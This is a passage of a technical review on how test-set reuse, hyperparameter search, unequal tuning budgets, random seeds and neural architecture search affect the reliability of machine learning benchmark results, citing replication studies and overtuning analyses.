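new accuracy ≈ 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2 (ImageNet)

PNASNet ranked first on the old ImageNet test set but third on the new one. It was therefore a false winner, but a harmless one, because it and the new leader both scored 72.2% on the new set.

### Why the scores fell

A drop like this could come from sampling error in the new set, a difference in the kind of images, or overfitting to the old set. Sampling error accounts for only about one percentage point in either direction. To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. If overfitting had built up over time, later models' gains on the old set would have shrunk on the new one. Instead, each extra point on the old set came with more than a point on the new one. The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that repeated selection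 was an unlikely cause of the drop.

The slopes above 1 are weaker evidence than they look. A model that gets 98% of images right has few borderline cases, so a slightly harder test costs it fewer points than it costs a model at 85%, whether or not either has overfitted. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that allows for this. Suppose that the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that a classifier of skill s gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ). Its accuracy is then

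Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

When accuracies are converted with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, images that are harder on average but have the same spread of difficulty lower every model's score by the same amount. On this scale, the four CIFAR-10 models in the table drop by 0.45, 0.47, 0.44 and 0.45, almost exactly as they would if the new images were uniformly harder. On ImageNet, the drop increases slightly, from 0.31 for AlexNet to 0.36 for PNASNet, so about 94% of the progress between them carries over to the new test set. The missing 6% could be overfitting, but it could also reflect a wider spread of difficulty or sampling error, which is nearly as large. These results leave little room for overfitting that built up over the years.

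A comparison between models cannot rule out inflation that is equal for all of them. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and think a proper test would need new images from exactly the original distribution. But their results make such uniform inflation unlikely. AlexNet, from 2012, predates most of the tuning on ImageNet and still lost 12.5 points. An even older type of classifier, which the team coded itself, lost 11.0. It is hard to see how so little reuse could have inflated these models' scores as much as a decade of reuse inflated the others'.

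The 2018 paper has more direct evidence for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues divided the training images into five parts, set one aside for testing, and trained on the other four plus the old test images. The held-out images came from the original collection, but researchers had not been ranking models on them, so accuracy should have been lower on them if reuse had inflated the old test scores. VGG-15 scored 93.0% on the old test set and between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out images. Two stronger architectures also did at least as well on the held-out images. The check is imperfect because many researchers tune on part of the training images, and it covers only three architectures. Recht and colleagues also found that near-duplicates between the old training and test images could account for at most one point of the drop. Retuning a VGG model over a grid of 175 settings recovered only 0.6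 points.

Small changes in how people choose the images can move accuracy this much. For ImageNet, the team built two more test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled candidates. Workers had accepted the images in the main new set 73% of the time on average, and average accuracy on that set was 11.8 points lower than on the original. It was 3.2 points lower on a set with an average acceptance rate of 85%, and 2.1 points higher on one with a rate of 93%. The models again ranked in nearly the same order as on the original set.

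But acceptance rates do not fully explain the drop. Workers had accepted the old validation images 71% of the time, so the main new set should have been slightly easier. The winner's curse may be one reason it was not. Each rate came from as few as ten workers, so images chosen for a high measured rate will tend to have a lower true rate.

### Why so much reuse did so little harm

Researchers who build only on clear improvements roughly follow the Ladder's rule, as Kaggle entrants seem to. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) added the explanation that models tend to get the same images wrong. They defined the similarity of two models as the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. For models with accuracies a and b that make mistakes independently, this would be ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Across the 2,145 pairs formed by 66 ImageNet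 models, independence would give an average similarity of 0.62, but the actual average was 0.85. All 66 models classified 27.8% of the images correctly, and all of them misclassified another 4.7%.

Similar models tend to score above or below their true accuracy together, as the Photo Quality entries did, so a new model is unlikely to get a lucky score on its own. Mania and colleagues used this to bound how many models one can reliably test on the same images. With 50,000 images and models fixed in advance, the usual calculation guarantees with 95% confidence that 257,397 models will all score within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Accounting for the observed similarity raises that number about fourfold. If all models also get the same easy images right and err independently on the rest, it rises to about 100 million. Real models depart from that assumption by agreeing on the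 harder images too, which probably makes the true number larger.

These figures do not cover adaptive choice, where the tree of possible models can easily contain 100 million. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity also helps in this case if a relatively small set of models can represent all the possible ones, but they do not show that the history of ImageNet meets this condition. They found high similarity among the models in a random search over 320 configurations and in an automated search for network designs, so it is not limited to published models. Similarity also allows for progress, since two models that agree on 85% of images can still differ in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

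ImageNet's 1,000 classes give its test set further protection. Learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer on a two-class task, but rules out only one option when there are m classes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* proves that, on a test set of n examples, an attack without prior knowledge of the labels can gain at most order √(k/(nm)) in accuracy from k queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as k is below roughly n/m. An attacker therefore needs at least about m times as many queries as on a two-class task to be sure of the same gain.

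Real attackers have prior knowledge, because they can start from a good model. The paper's best attack on ImageNet took an ordinary classifier's two most likely classes for each image and used the feedback only to choose between them, which makes the task nearly a two-class one. With 5,000 queries, it raised the score by about 3 points. With as many queries, the majority vote of random guesses described for Kaggle would gain about 7 points on a two-class task with 50,000 items. Well-meaning researchers are unlikely to stumble on such an attack. The number of classes cannot be the main reason for the low overfitting, though, because there was also little overfitting on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, and in the Kaggle contests that Roelofs and colleagues surveyed, many of which had fewer.

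### Tuning on the test set on purpose

The replications measured the combined effect of a decade of work across a whole field, with no record of who had tuned on which data. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, October 2026) measured the effect of a single search under controlled conditions. Tuning on the test set is more common than textbooks suggest. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used library, keeps whichever version of the model scores best on the validation images, and many papers report results on those same images.

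The experiment used CIFAR-10, a small artificial benchmark called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks from a collection called GLUE. These were RTE (does one sentence follow from another?), MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) and CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?). For each benchmark, the researchers took eight architectures and repeated the following procedure 30 times for each:

1. Draw a new training set at random and divide the remaining examples equally into a validation set and a test set.
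2. Train 30 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters, including the random seed.
3. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
4. Subtract the first model's test accuracy from the second's.

This required 36,000 trained models and about 8,000 GPU-hours, or 13 minutes per model on average. Because the validation and test sets are interchangeable, the average difference in step 4 equals the amount by which picking a model on the test set inflates its score on that set.

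| Benchmark | Test examples | Average gain per architecture (points) | Searches with no gain | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 41% | None |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 48% | None |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 26% | None |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 13% | One neighbouring pair |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 20% | One neighbouring pair |

Searches that showed no gain almost always did so because the same model had won on both sets. The average gain for CIFAR-10 was 0.12 points. The formula for the expected maximum gives nearly 0.5 points for thirty equally good models with independent errors. The smaller figure makes sense if a few configurations are clearly better than the rest and the models' errors overlap.

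The researchers also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 images from the earlier replication. Models picked on the test set averaged 86.12% and models picked on the validation set averaged 86.16%, a difference well within the noise. Tuning on the test set therefore found equally good models but overstated their accuracy. For comparison, the researchers also trained models directly on the test examples, which raised accuracy to between 98.9% and 100%. Training this way lets a model memorise the answers, whereas choosing between finished models by test score uses only the information in those scores.

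Fregonara and colleagues report a statistically significant gain for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. The significance test shows little more than that the two rules sometimes pick different models, because the model picked on the test set has the highest test score of the 30 and the difference can therefore never be negative. The size of the gain is more informative. In 20 of the 24 combinations in the main analysis (MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and MRPC), it was smaller than the standard deviation of the architecture's accuracy across repetitions. The same was true of 15 of the 16 combinations for RTE and CoLA. This is a lenient standard, though, because inflation always has the same sign and so doesn't average out over many repetitions or papers as noise does.

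The stable rankings depend on everybody tuning in the same way. On MRPC, the language model DeBERTa came first with 86.2% and RoBERTa second with 86.0% when both were tuned on validation data. RoBERTa reached 87.1% when tuned on the test set, so it would have taken first place if its developers alone had done this. The runner-up would also have overtaken the leader this way on RTE and MNIST-1D, but not on CIFAR-10 or CoLA. Fregonara and colleagues accept that mixed comparisons favour whoever tunes on the test set. They want researchers to report the practice openly and to regard it as normal. Open reporting would help readers spot unequal comparisons, but the results do not justify comparing scores from models tuned on a small test set with scores from models tuned on validation data.

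Thirty configurations is also a small number to search, although a single follow-up with 100 configurations and larger data sets found about the same share of searches without any gain (53%, compared with 57%). The search was random, and a method that learns from earlier scores might exploit the test set more. The largest model had 142 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading language models. Each estimate also covers a single search, while inflation on a public benchmark can accumulate over thousands of them, so the replications remain the better evidence for that longer process.

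### Rankings and the choice of tasks

Even a ranking that holds up on a fresh test set can depend on which tasks the field chose to test. The SuperGLUE benchmark ranks models by their average score on eight language tasks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the results of about 55 models, most of them Transformer variants, and recalculated the ranking for every possible subset of those tasks. The 70 subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes. Some of this variation must be noise, since such similar models often have nearly equal scores, and the counts do not separate noise from real differences between tasks.

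Dehghani and colleagues argue that a method needs luck as well as merit to succeed, because it has to suit the tasks the community happens to have adopted. Success then attracts more research and tuning, which widens the method's lead over others that might have done as well with the same effort. Testing on new images of the same kind cannot reveal this problem.

For image classifiers, the choice of data set seems to have mattered less. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a data set as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main architectures of the ImageNet years on it, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier ones by a similar amount. These architectures were successive milestones, so they probably differed more in quality than the SuperGLUE models did. The result is therefore stronger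 evidence for the large steps in the field's progress than for the order of close rivals.

According to Hardt (2026), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the primary scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models rather than their scores. The replications fit this view well, since accuracy on slightly different images could be 12 points lower than the published figure while the models' order barely changed.

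Hardt does not extend this confidence to language models. According to the essay announcing the book, developers train these models on vast amounts of internet text, and evaluators neither know nor control how much of it resembles the test. A weaker model can then rank higher because it was better prepared. Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them, which removes much of the difference in preparation but adds a training run for each model. This does not fix another problem with benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest ones.

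## Hyperparameter search that goes on too long

Fregonara and colleagues stopped their searches after 30 hyperparameter configurations, but automatic tuning software often tries hundreds or thousands. For each one, the software trains a model and scores it on validation data. The tuner uses only the configurations and their scores, so *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) classes the usual approach as black-box optimisation.

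Grid search tries every combination of a few values per hyperparameter, so the number of trials grows quickly. Five values for each of six hyperparameters make 15,625 combinations. Random search draws each configuration independently, so it is a form of best-of-N and can stop after any number of trials. Bayesian optimisation is adaptive. After each trial, the tuner fits a statistical model (often a Gaussian process) to the scores so far. The model predicts the score of any untried configuration and how uncertain that prediction is. The tuner then tries a configuration whose predicted score is either good or very uncertain. A language model can also choose the next configuration. LLMTuna, a tool released with *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), has a language model do this using the earlier results and any background the user supplies, such as the training code.

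With any of these methods, the researcher normally keeps track of the configuration with the best validation score so far and uses it when the budget runs out. As the search continues, the true performance of this running best can get worse even though its validation score can only improve.

### Overtuning, with an example

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define *overtuning* as the true error of the current running best minus the lowest true error of any running best so far. *Relative overtuning* divides this by the largest true improvement that the search had achieved. If E₁, …, Eᵣ are the true errors of the successive running bests and M is the smallest of them, then

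overtuning = Eᵣ − M

relative overtuning = (Eᵣ − M) / (E₁ − M).

Suppose that a search of 160 trials has five running bests:

| Found at trial | Validation error (%) | True error (%) | Overtuning (points) | Relative overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 0 | undefined |
| 4 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 17.0 | 18.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 160 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

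The last 148 trials lowered the validation error by one point but raised the true error by 0.6 points, a fifth of the 3-point reduction achieved by trial 12. If every trial used the same amount of compute, these 148 used over 90% of the total. If the final true error had been 21.6%, relative overtuning would have been 1.2, and the researcher would have done better to keep the first configuration. Schneider and colleagues call overtuning severe when the relative value exceeds 1.

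Overtuning is separate from the gap between validation and true error, which grows from 1.0 to 2.6 points in the example. A gap that was the same for every configuration would do no harm. Overtuning also does not count configurations that never led on validation. If one of these had a true error of 17.5%, the search's final choice would be 1.1 points worse, but its overtuning would still be 0.6 points.

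Overtuning doesn't show that the search was a mistake, since 18.6% is still much better than the 21.0% at the start. It is also measured in hindsight and can never be negative, so its average is above zero even in the basic model of selection, where more search never makes the winner worse on average. If validation scores carried no information about true quality, a random search over 500 configurations would have about seven running bests on average, and the last would truly be the best of them about one time in six.

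### How often it happens

Several research groups have published complete records of their searches, with validation and test results for each configuration. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven such collections to measure overtuning without training new models. The searches were random or ran through a fixed grid in simulated random order, and they ranged from about 29 to 62,208 configurations.

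They calculated relative overtuning only for runs in which some running best had improved on the first configuration's test result by at least 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. This avoided dividing by numbers close to zero, but it excluded about 38.5% of runs. The published figures of 60% without overtuning and 10% with severe overtuning therefore cover only the remaining runs. The last column below converts them to shares of all runs.

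| Outcome | Share of runs above the threshold | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| No overtuning | 60% | 37% |
| Relative overtuning above 0 and up to 1 | 30% | 18% |
| Relative overtuning above 1 | 10% | 6% |
| True gain below 0.001 | left out | 38.5% |

In about a quarter of the runs with overtuning in the first column, less than a tenth of the achieved gain was lost.

The excluded runs can still involve overtuning, since they include any search in which the first configuration was truly the best of the running bests and every later one was worse. On the other hand, "true" error here means error on a finite test set, and selecting the lowest of several noisy test errors tends to give a value that is too low, which exaggerates overtuning. It is hard to say which bias is larger, so the percentages are best read as rough.

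Overtuning rates also vary a great deal between collections. Small networks trained on four regression data sets showed almost no overtuning. In two other collections, more than half the runs showed some overtuning, and more than 15% showed severe overtuning.

### Data size, metric, resampling and search method

One of those two collections comes from Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*. They tuned four learning algorithms on ten two-class data sets and varied the amount of data, the metric and the validation method. Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 of these random searches, each with 500 configurations. They estimated how each factor changes the odds of any overtuning and, where overtuning occurs, its relative size. The table converts their coefficients into multipliers.

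| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| 5-fold cross-validation instead of a single split | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| 5-fold cross-validation repeated five times, instead of a single split | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
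| CatBoost instead of Elastic Net | × 5.0 | × 15 |

In 5-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into five parts, trains five models that each leave out a different part, and averages their scores on the parts left out. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and log loss penalises confident wrong predictions. The choice of algorithm matters most. CatBoost, which builds large collections of decision trees, is far more flexible than Elastic Net, a linear model, so its configurations can fit the quirks of a validation set in more ways.

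More data and better validation reduce the frequency and size of overtuning, which fits the basic model's prediction that overtuning falls as measurement noise falls. Overtuning was more likely in longer searches, but the effect levelled off, and the fitted curve peaked at about 380 of the 500 trials.

Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two Bayesian optimisation programs, HEBO and SMAC3, which steer towards configurations that score well on the validation set. Over 250 trials, the odds of overtuning were 9% higher with HEBO and 21% higher with SMAC3 than with random search, but where overtuning occurred, it was about a quarter smaller. HEBO's final choice was also slightly closer to the truly best configuration it had tried, by 0.2 points of ROC AUC. One plausible reason is that the programs fit a Gaussian process or similar model, which smooths out some of the noise before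 they choose where to look next.

*Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) also found that no search method overfitted enough to need early stopping. It followed several methods for 200 trials, including some that chose the learning algorithm as well as its hyperparameters. Validation and test regret (the shortfall from the best result) fell together, with only small gaps between them late in the search.

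### Stopping the search early

A long search can waste compute even when it does no damage. Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, proposed a rule that stops Bayesian optimisation once the remaining improvement is too small to measure. Let ε be the largest error in any configuration's validation score, and r the amount by which the running best falls short of the best possible validation score. The running best's true error can then exceed the lowest possible true error by at most

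r + 2ε.

More search reduces only r, so it helps little once r is smaller than ε. Both are unknown, but the tuner can estimate them. For r, it takes a pessimistic estimate of the best configuration tried so far and subtracts an optimistic estimate of the best configuration anywhere in the search space. For ε, it uses the standard deviation of the cross-validation score of the best configuration so far, calculated from the differences between folds. The search stops when the estimate of r falls below the estimate of ε.

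Makarova and colleagues tested this on 19 small data sets, tuning random forests and XGBoost (both based on decision trees) with a full budget of 200 trials. They also tested simpler rules, such as stopping when the best result so far hasn't changed for a set number of trials.

| Stopping rule | Time saved, random forest | Rise in test error | Time saved, XGBoost | Rise in test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
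| Proposed rule | 32% | 0.4% | 14% | 0.3% |
| Proposed rule, looser threshold | 58% | 1.3% | 22% | 0.6% |
| No change for 50 trials | 50% | 1.5% | 50% | 2.1% |
| No change for 10 trials | 84% | 3.1% | 84% | 5.1% |

The rises are relative, so a 5.1% rise would take an error of 10% to about 10.5%. Some searches had a lower test error at the stopping point than at the end, but no rule lowered the average. The typical search was still reducing test error when the rules stopped it, though very slowly. With XGBoost, the last 84% of the search time reduced test error by only about a twentieth.

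Schneider and colleagues later added the proposed rule to HEBO. The rule lowered the odds of overtuning by about 42%, but final test performance got worse nearly as often as it got better, because some searches stopped before they had found a good configuration. The main reason to stop early is therefore to save compute.

### Better measurements and more cautious choices

Cross-validation improves the choice itself but takes more compute. With 5-fold cross-validation, each configuration takes five training runs instead of one, and repeating it five times takes 25. In the analysis by Schneider and colleagues, five runs per configuration brought the final choice closer to the truly best configuration by about 0.006 on average across the three metrics, and 25 runs by about 0.007, so most of the benefit came from the first fivefold increase in compute.

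Nagler and colleagues found a method that uses less compute in some cases. Tuners normally score all configurations on the same split of the data, whereas their method, reshuffling, draws a new random split for each configuration. An error shared equally by all configurations doesn't affect which one wins, but similar configurations share more of their error than dissimilar ones do. On an unlucky split, a whole region of poor settings can therefore look better than the region around the true optimum. Reshuffling makes the errors of neighbouring configurations more independent, so some configurations near the optimum will probably still score well. If errors are strongly correlated across the whole search space, however, the fixed split already gives a fair comparison and reshuffling only adds noise.

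With ROC AUC as the metric, a single reshuffled split gave final test performance similar to that of standard 5-fold cross-validation, with one training run per configuration instead of five. Reshuffling had little effect on cross-validation, which already uses every example for validation once. With log loss and small samples, reshuffling usually made the result worse.

The reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues confirms that reshuffling helps only in some settings. Across all settings combined, it slightly increased overtuning. For a single split scored by ROC AUC, it cut the odds of overtuning by 23% and brought the final choice 0.6 points of ROC AUC closer to the best configuration tried. It also widened the gap between the winner's validation and test scores by 5.5 points, which shows that a method can inflate the reported score and still choose a better model.

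Another remedy is to choose the final configuration by the score that the Gaussian process predicts for it, which takes neighbouring configurations into account. An isolated high score then counts for less than one surrounded by other good scores. This form of Bayesian shrinkage can change which configuration wins, and it needs no extra training runs. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 thesis by Lévesque, who tuned support vector machines on 118 data sets and found that this rule improved performance on new data. They do not report by how much. In the same thesis, setting aside data for the final choice made performance worse, because it left less data for the search.

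### When one method gets more tuning than another

A paper that proposes a new method usually compares the new method's best configuration with an older method's best, and the result depends on how hard the researchers searched for each. Suppose the two methods are equally good, with pools like the one in the worked example at the beginning (t = 0.4, s = 0.3). If the researchers try 1,000 configurations of the new method and 10 of the old one, the new method's winner will on average score 0.85 points higher, and 0.55 points of that lead will be real. But the real lead comes from the larger search, so it would be a mistake to credit it to the method. Replication on new images or text cannot expose this mistake, because fresh test data would remove only the inflated part of the lead.

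Several papers from 2017 to 2019 brought the problem to wide attention. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retuned the LSTM, a 1997 network design that researchers were using as a baseline for newer designs. They measured perplexity on Penn Treebank, a small text dataset. Perplexity reflects how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

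| Design | Published test perplexity | After retuning, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS cell, designed by automated search | 62.4 (54 million) | 59.7 |

The oldest design went from last place to first. Besides tuning the models, Melis and colleagues also adjusted how they regularised them and allocated parameters. They acknowledged their set-up might favour the LSTM, but thought it more likely that the original developers of the Recurrent Highway Network had already tuned it more thoroughly. The NAS cell also gained relatively little, having already been through an extensive search.

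They checked how much of the LSTM's gain was luck by retraining the winning configurations with new random seeds. The tuner's best validation perplexities were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns. The tuner tried about 1,500 configurations for one LSTM. If they had all been equally good, the luckiest would have been about 3.4 standard deviations better than average. On Penn Treebank, reruns varied by about 0.4 points of perplexity, far less than the LSTM's improvement. Despite its length, the search mostly found real improvements.

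*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) found a similar problem in image generation. It compared versions of the generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Most versions reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and none consistently beat the original. *Winner's Curse?* (Sculley and colleagues, 2018) then argued that empirical rigour in machine learning had perhaps not kept pace with new results. It gave examples where this had slowed progress, and discussed the incentives behind the problem.

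### Expected validation performance

One response is to report results for every search budget instead of one. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a curve of *expected validation performance*, which shows the best validation score a researcher should expect after n random trials. It needs no extra training. Suppose that a researcher has run N trials and sorted their scores from lowest to highest as v₁, …, v_N. The estimate for a budget of n trials is

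Σᵢ vᵢ · [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ].

The term in brackets is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn at random, with replacement, from the N observed ones. With accuracies of 80, 82, 84 and 90, the expected best is 84.0 after one trial and 86.0 after two. Plotting the expected best against the number of trials for two methods shows whether one leads at every budget or only after a long search. When Dodge and colleagues applied their approach to published results, the computing time needed to reach a given accuracy ranged from hours to weeks.

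*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that this estimate is biased downward because drawing with replacement can pick the same trial twice. Without replacement, vᵢ is the highest of n scores with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the example, drawing without replacement raises the expected best of two from 86.0 to 86.7. However, an unbiased estimate can vary more from sample to sample and so lead to more wrong conclusions about which model is better.

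The curve shows the search budget but doesn't remove score inflation, because it uses validation scores. It also depends on the range of configurations searched. A researcher who knows from earlier experiments where to look will get a better curve, but the curve won't include those experiments.

### Searching over random seeds

The random seed, which determines a network's initial weights and other random choices in training, is the easiest hyperparameter to search because it has endless possible values. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) scanned up to 10,000 seeds on the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy varied little on average, but it was easy to find seeds that did much better or worse than the rest. Picard noted that computer vision papers commonly reported a single run, so readers could not tell whether a better result came from the method or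 the seed.

Jordan's measurements on CIFAR-10 showed that a lucky seed seldom produces a better model. Even the best of 10,000 seeds would truly be only about 0.03 points better than average.

In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) nevertheless recommends tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter, especially for pretrained language models, which are quite sensitive to it. This fits Jordan's finding for the large version of BERT. Bethard warns against fixing a single seed for replicability and against comparing methods by score distributions that vary only the seed. More than half of 85 recent language-processing papers used seeds in one of these risky ways.

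### Tuning budgets in language-model training

Unequal tuning is still a problem in language model training. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, examined optimisers, the algorithms that update a network's weights during training. Many papers had claimed that a new optimiser was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Several had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

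Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten rivals equally thoroughly, changing one hyperparameter at a time until nothing improved. They measured speed mainly by how much text a model needed to reach a given loss. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the speedup fell to about 1.1 times. Some of the claimed progress was real, but much came from a weak baseline. Giving all optimisers the same settings would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

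Fair comparisons take a lot of compute. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all of these models were discarded, but they provided the evidence for the comparison. To save compute, the benchmark tuned its optimisers on shorter training runs and reused the settings for longer ones. Even two extensive tuning efforts can produce different winners. This benchmark ranked the optimisers AdEMAMix and Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly faster than Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size (how much data each update uses) and partly to their own wider search over learning rates for larger models.

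Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in training, as the learning rate falls. Tuners that save compute by abandoning trials with poor early scores may therefore discard the trial that would have finished best.

The self-tuning track of AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, avoids this kind of unequal tuning. According to *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), each entry must use a single fixed set of hyperparameters for nine training tasks. Developers can still search for a good set before they enter, but it has to work on all nine tasks, which makes it much harder to win by tuning to the noise of one.

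## Neural architecture search and its compute cost

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers, including the operation each one performs and how they connect. Ordinary hyperparameter search usually keeps the architecture fixed, while neural architecture search uses a program to design it. The program proposes designs, trains each one briefly, scores them on validation data and uses the scores to improve its next proposals. When the budget runs out, the researchers train the best-scoring design in full. The early searches used enormous amounts of compute because a search may train thousands of designs.

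### A controller that designs networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) described each network design as a list of choices, such as the height, width and number of filters in each layer. A small recurrent network, the controller, generated the list one choice at a time, with probabilities that depended on the earlier choices. The system then built the network, trained it for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and validated it on 5,000 others. The controller's reward, R, was the highest validation accuracy from the last five epochs, cubed.

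After each batch of m designs, the system moved the controller's weights θ in the direction

(1/m) · Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | earlier choices; θ) · (Rₖ − b),

where aₜ is the t-th choice in design k and b is a running average of past rewards. Each gradient points towards making a choice more likely. Choices in designs that beat the average therefore became more probable, and choices in the other designs less so.

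Zoph and Le's system trained 12,800 designs, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The best one had 39 layers and a test error of 4.47%, while a comparable human design, DenseNet, had reached 3.74%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which increased the parameters from 7.1 to 37.4 million and cut the error to 3.65%. The resulting lead over DenseNet, 0.09 points, amounts to nine of the 10,000 test images. In Jordan's experiments, reruns of a single network on CIFAR-10 varied by more than that, so the result doesn't show which design was better. A later DenseNet, which used a technique the search lacked, had an error of 3.46%.

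*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives the length of the search as 28 days, while the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) gives three to four weeks. Running 800 GPUs for 28 days takes 22,400 GPU-days, or about 538,000 GPU-hours. A footnote in the 2017 paper mislabels this figure as 22,400 GPU-hours.

The 2017 system, NASNet, needed about a tenth as many GPU-days, partly because its GPUs were faster. Its controller designed only two small building blocks, or cells, and the researchers decided how to stack them. The search tried 20,000 designs in 2,000 GPU-days (500 GPUs for four days). To save time, it used CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet, stacked only a few cells and trained each network for 20 epochs. The team then trained the top 250 designs fully to find the best one, stacked more copies of its cells and trained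 the larger network on ImageNet.

The search that produced NASNet gave a much clearer gain than the 2016 search. NASNet classified 82.7% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human-designed network. It also matched the best unpublished one with 44% fewer operations per image. Part of the gain came from the training recipe, since the team had also invented a regularisation method that considerably improved the final networks.

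### Cheaper scores and what they miss

The NASNet search scored designs by briefly training small networks on small images, which added a second proxy. This score stood in for validation accuracy after full training, which itself stands in for accuracy on fresh data. Later methods used even less compute. With early stopping, the search trains every design briefly and continues only with the most promising ones. With weight sharing, it trains one large network that contains all the candidate operations, and each design is a part of that network and uses its weights. Some "zero-cost" scores need almost no training, though *OptiProxy-NAS* (2025) warns that they may bias the search.

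Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, estimated the compute per design on two standard tasks:

| How the search scores a design | Penn Treebank | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training, as in earlier random searches | 12 GPU-hours | 4 GPU-hours |
| Early stopping | 9 GPU-minutes | 19 GPU-minutes |
| Shared weights | 0.2 GPU-minutes | 0.8 GPU-minutes |

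A cheap score only has to put designs in the right order. Kendall's τ measures this by comparing the order of every pair of designs under two scores. It is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so it runs from −1 to 1, and a τ of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs agree. Li and Talwalkar's rerun of DARTS, a popular weight-sharing method, provides a small example. Four searches produced four designs, and the researchers trained each from scratch:

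| Design | Test error after 100 epochs (%) | Test error after 600 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.63 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 7.67 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 8.38 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 7.51 | 3.05 |

Only two of the six pairs keep their order, so τ is −0.33, and the early leader finishes last. Short training favours architectures that learn quickly, so the ranking can reverse with longer training, as it can for optimisers.

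Four designs are too few to estimate how well short training works in general. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, fully trained 32 random designs from the set that DARTS can choose from, each with two different seeds, and got a τ of 0.48 between the two rankings. They also ranked another 32 designs as networks of 8 cells, the usual size during the search, and as networks of 20 cells, the usual final size. The τ between these rankings was 0.54, and some designs moved by up to 18 places. Yang and colleagues regard this as evidence that searching with shallow networks is unreliable. But changing only the seed disturbed the ranking at least as much, so the experiment does not show that depth adds any error.

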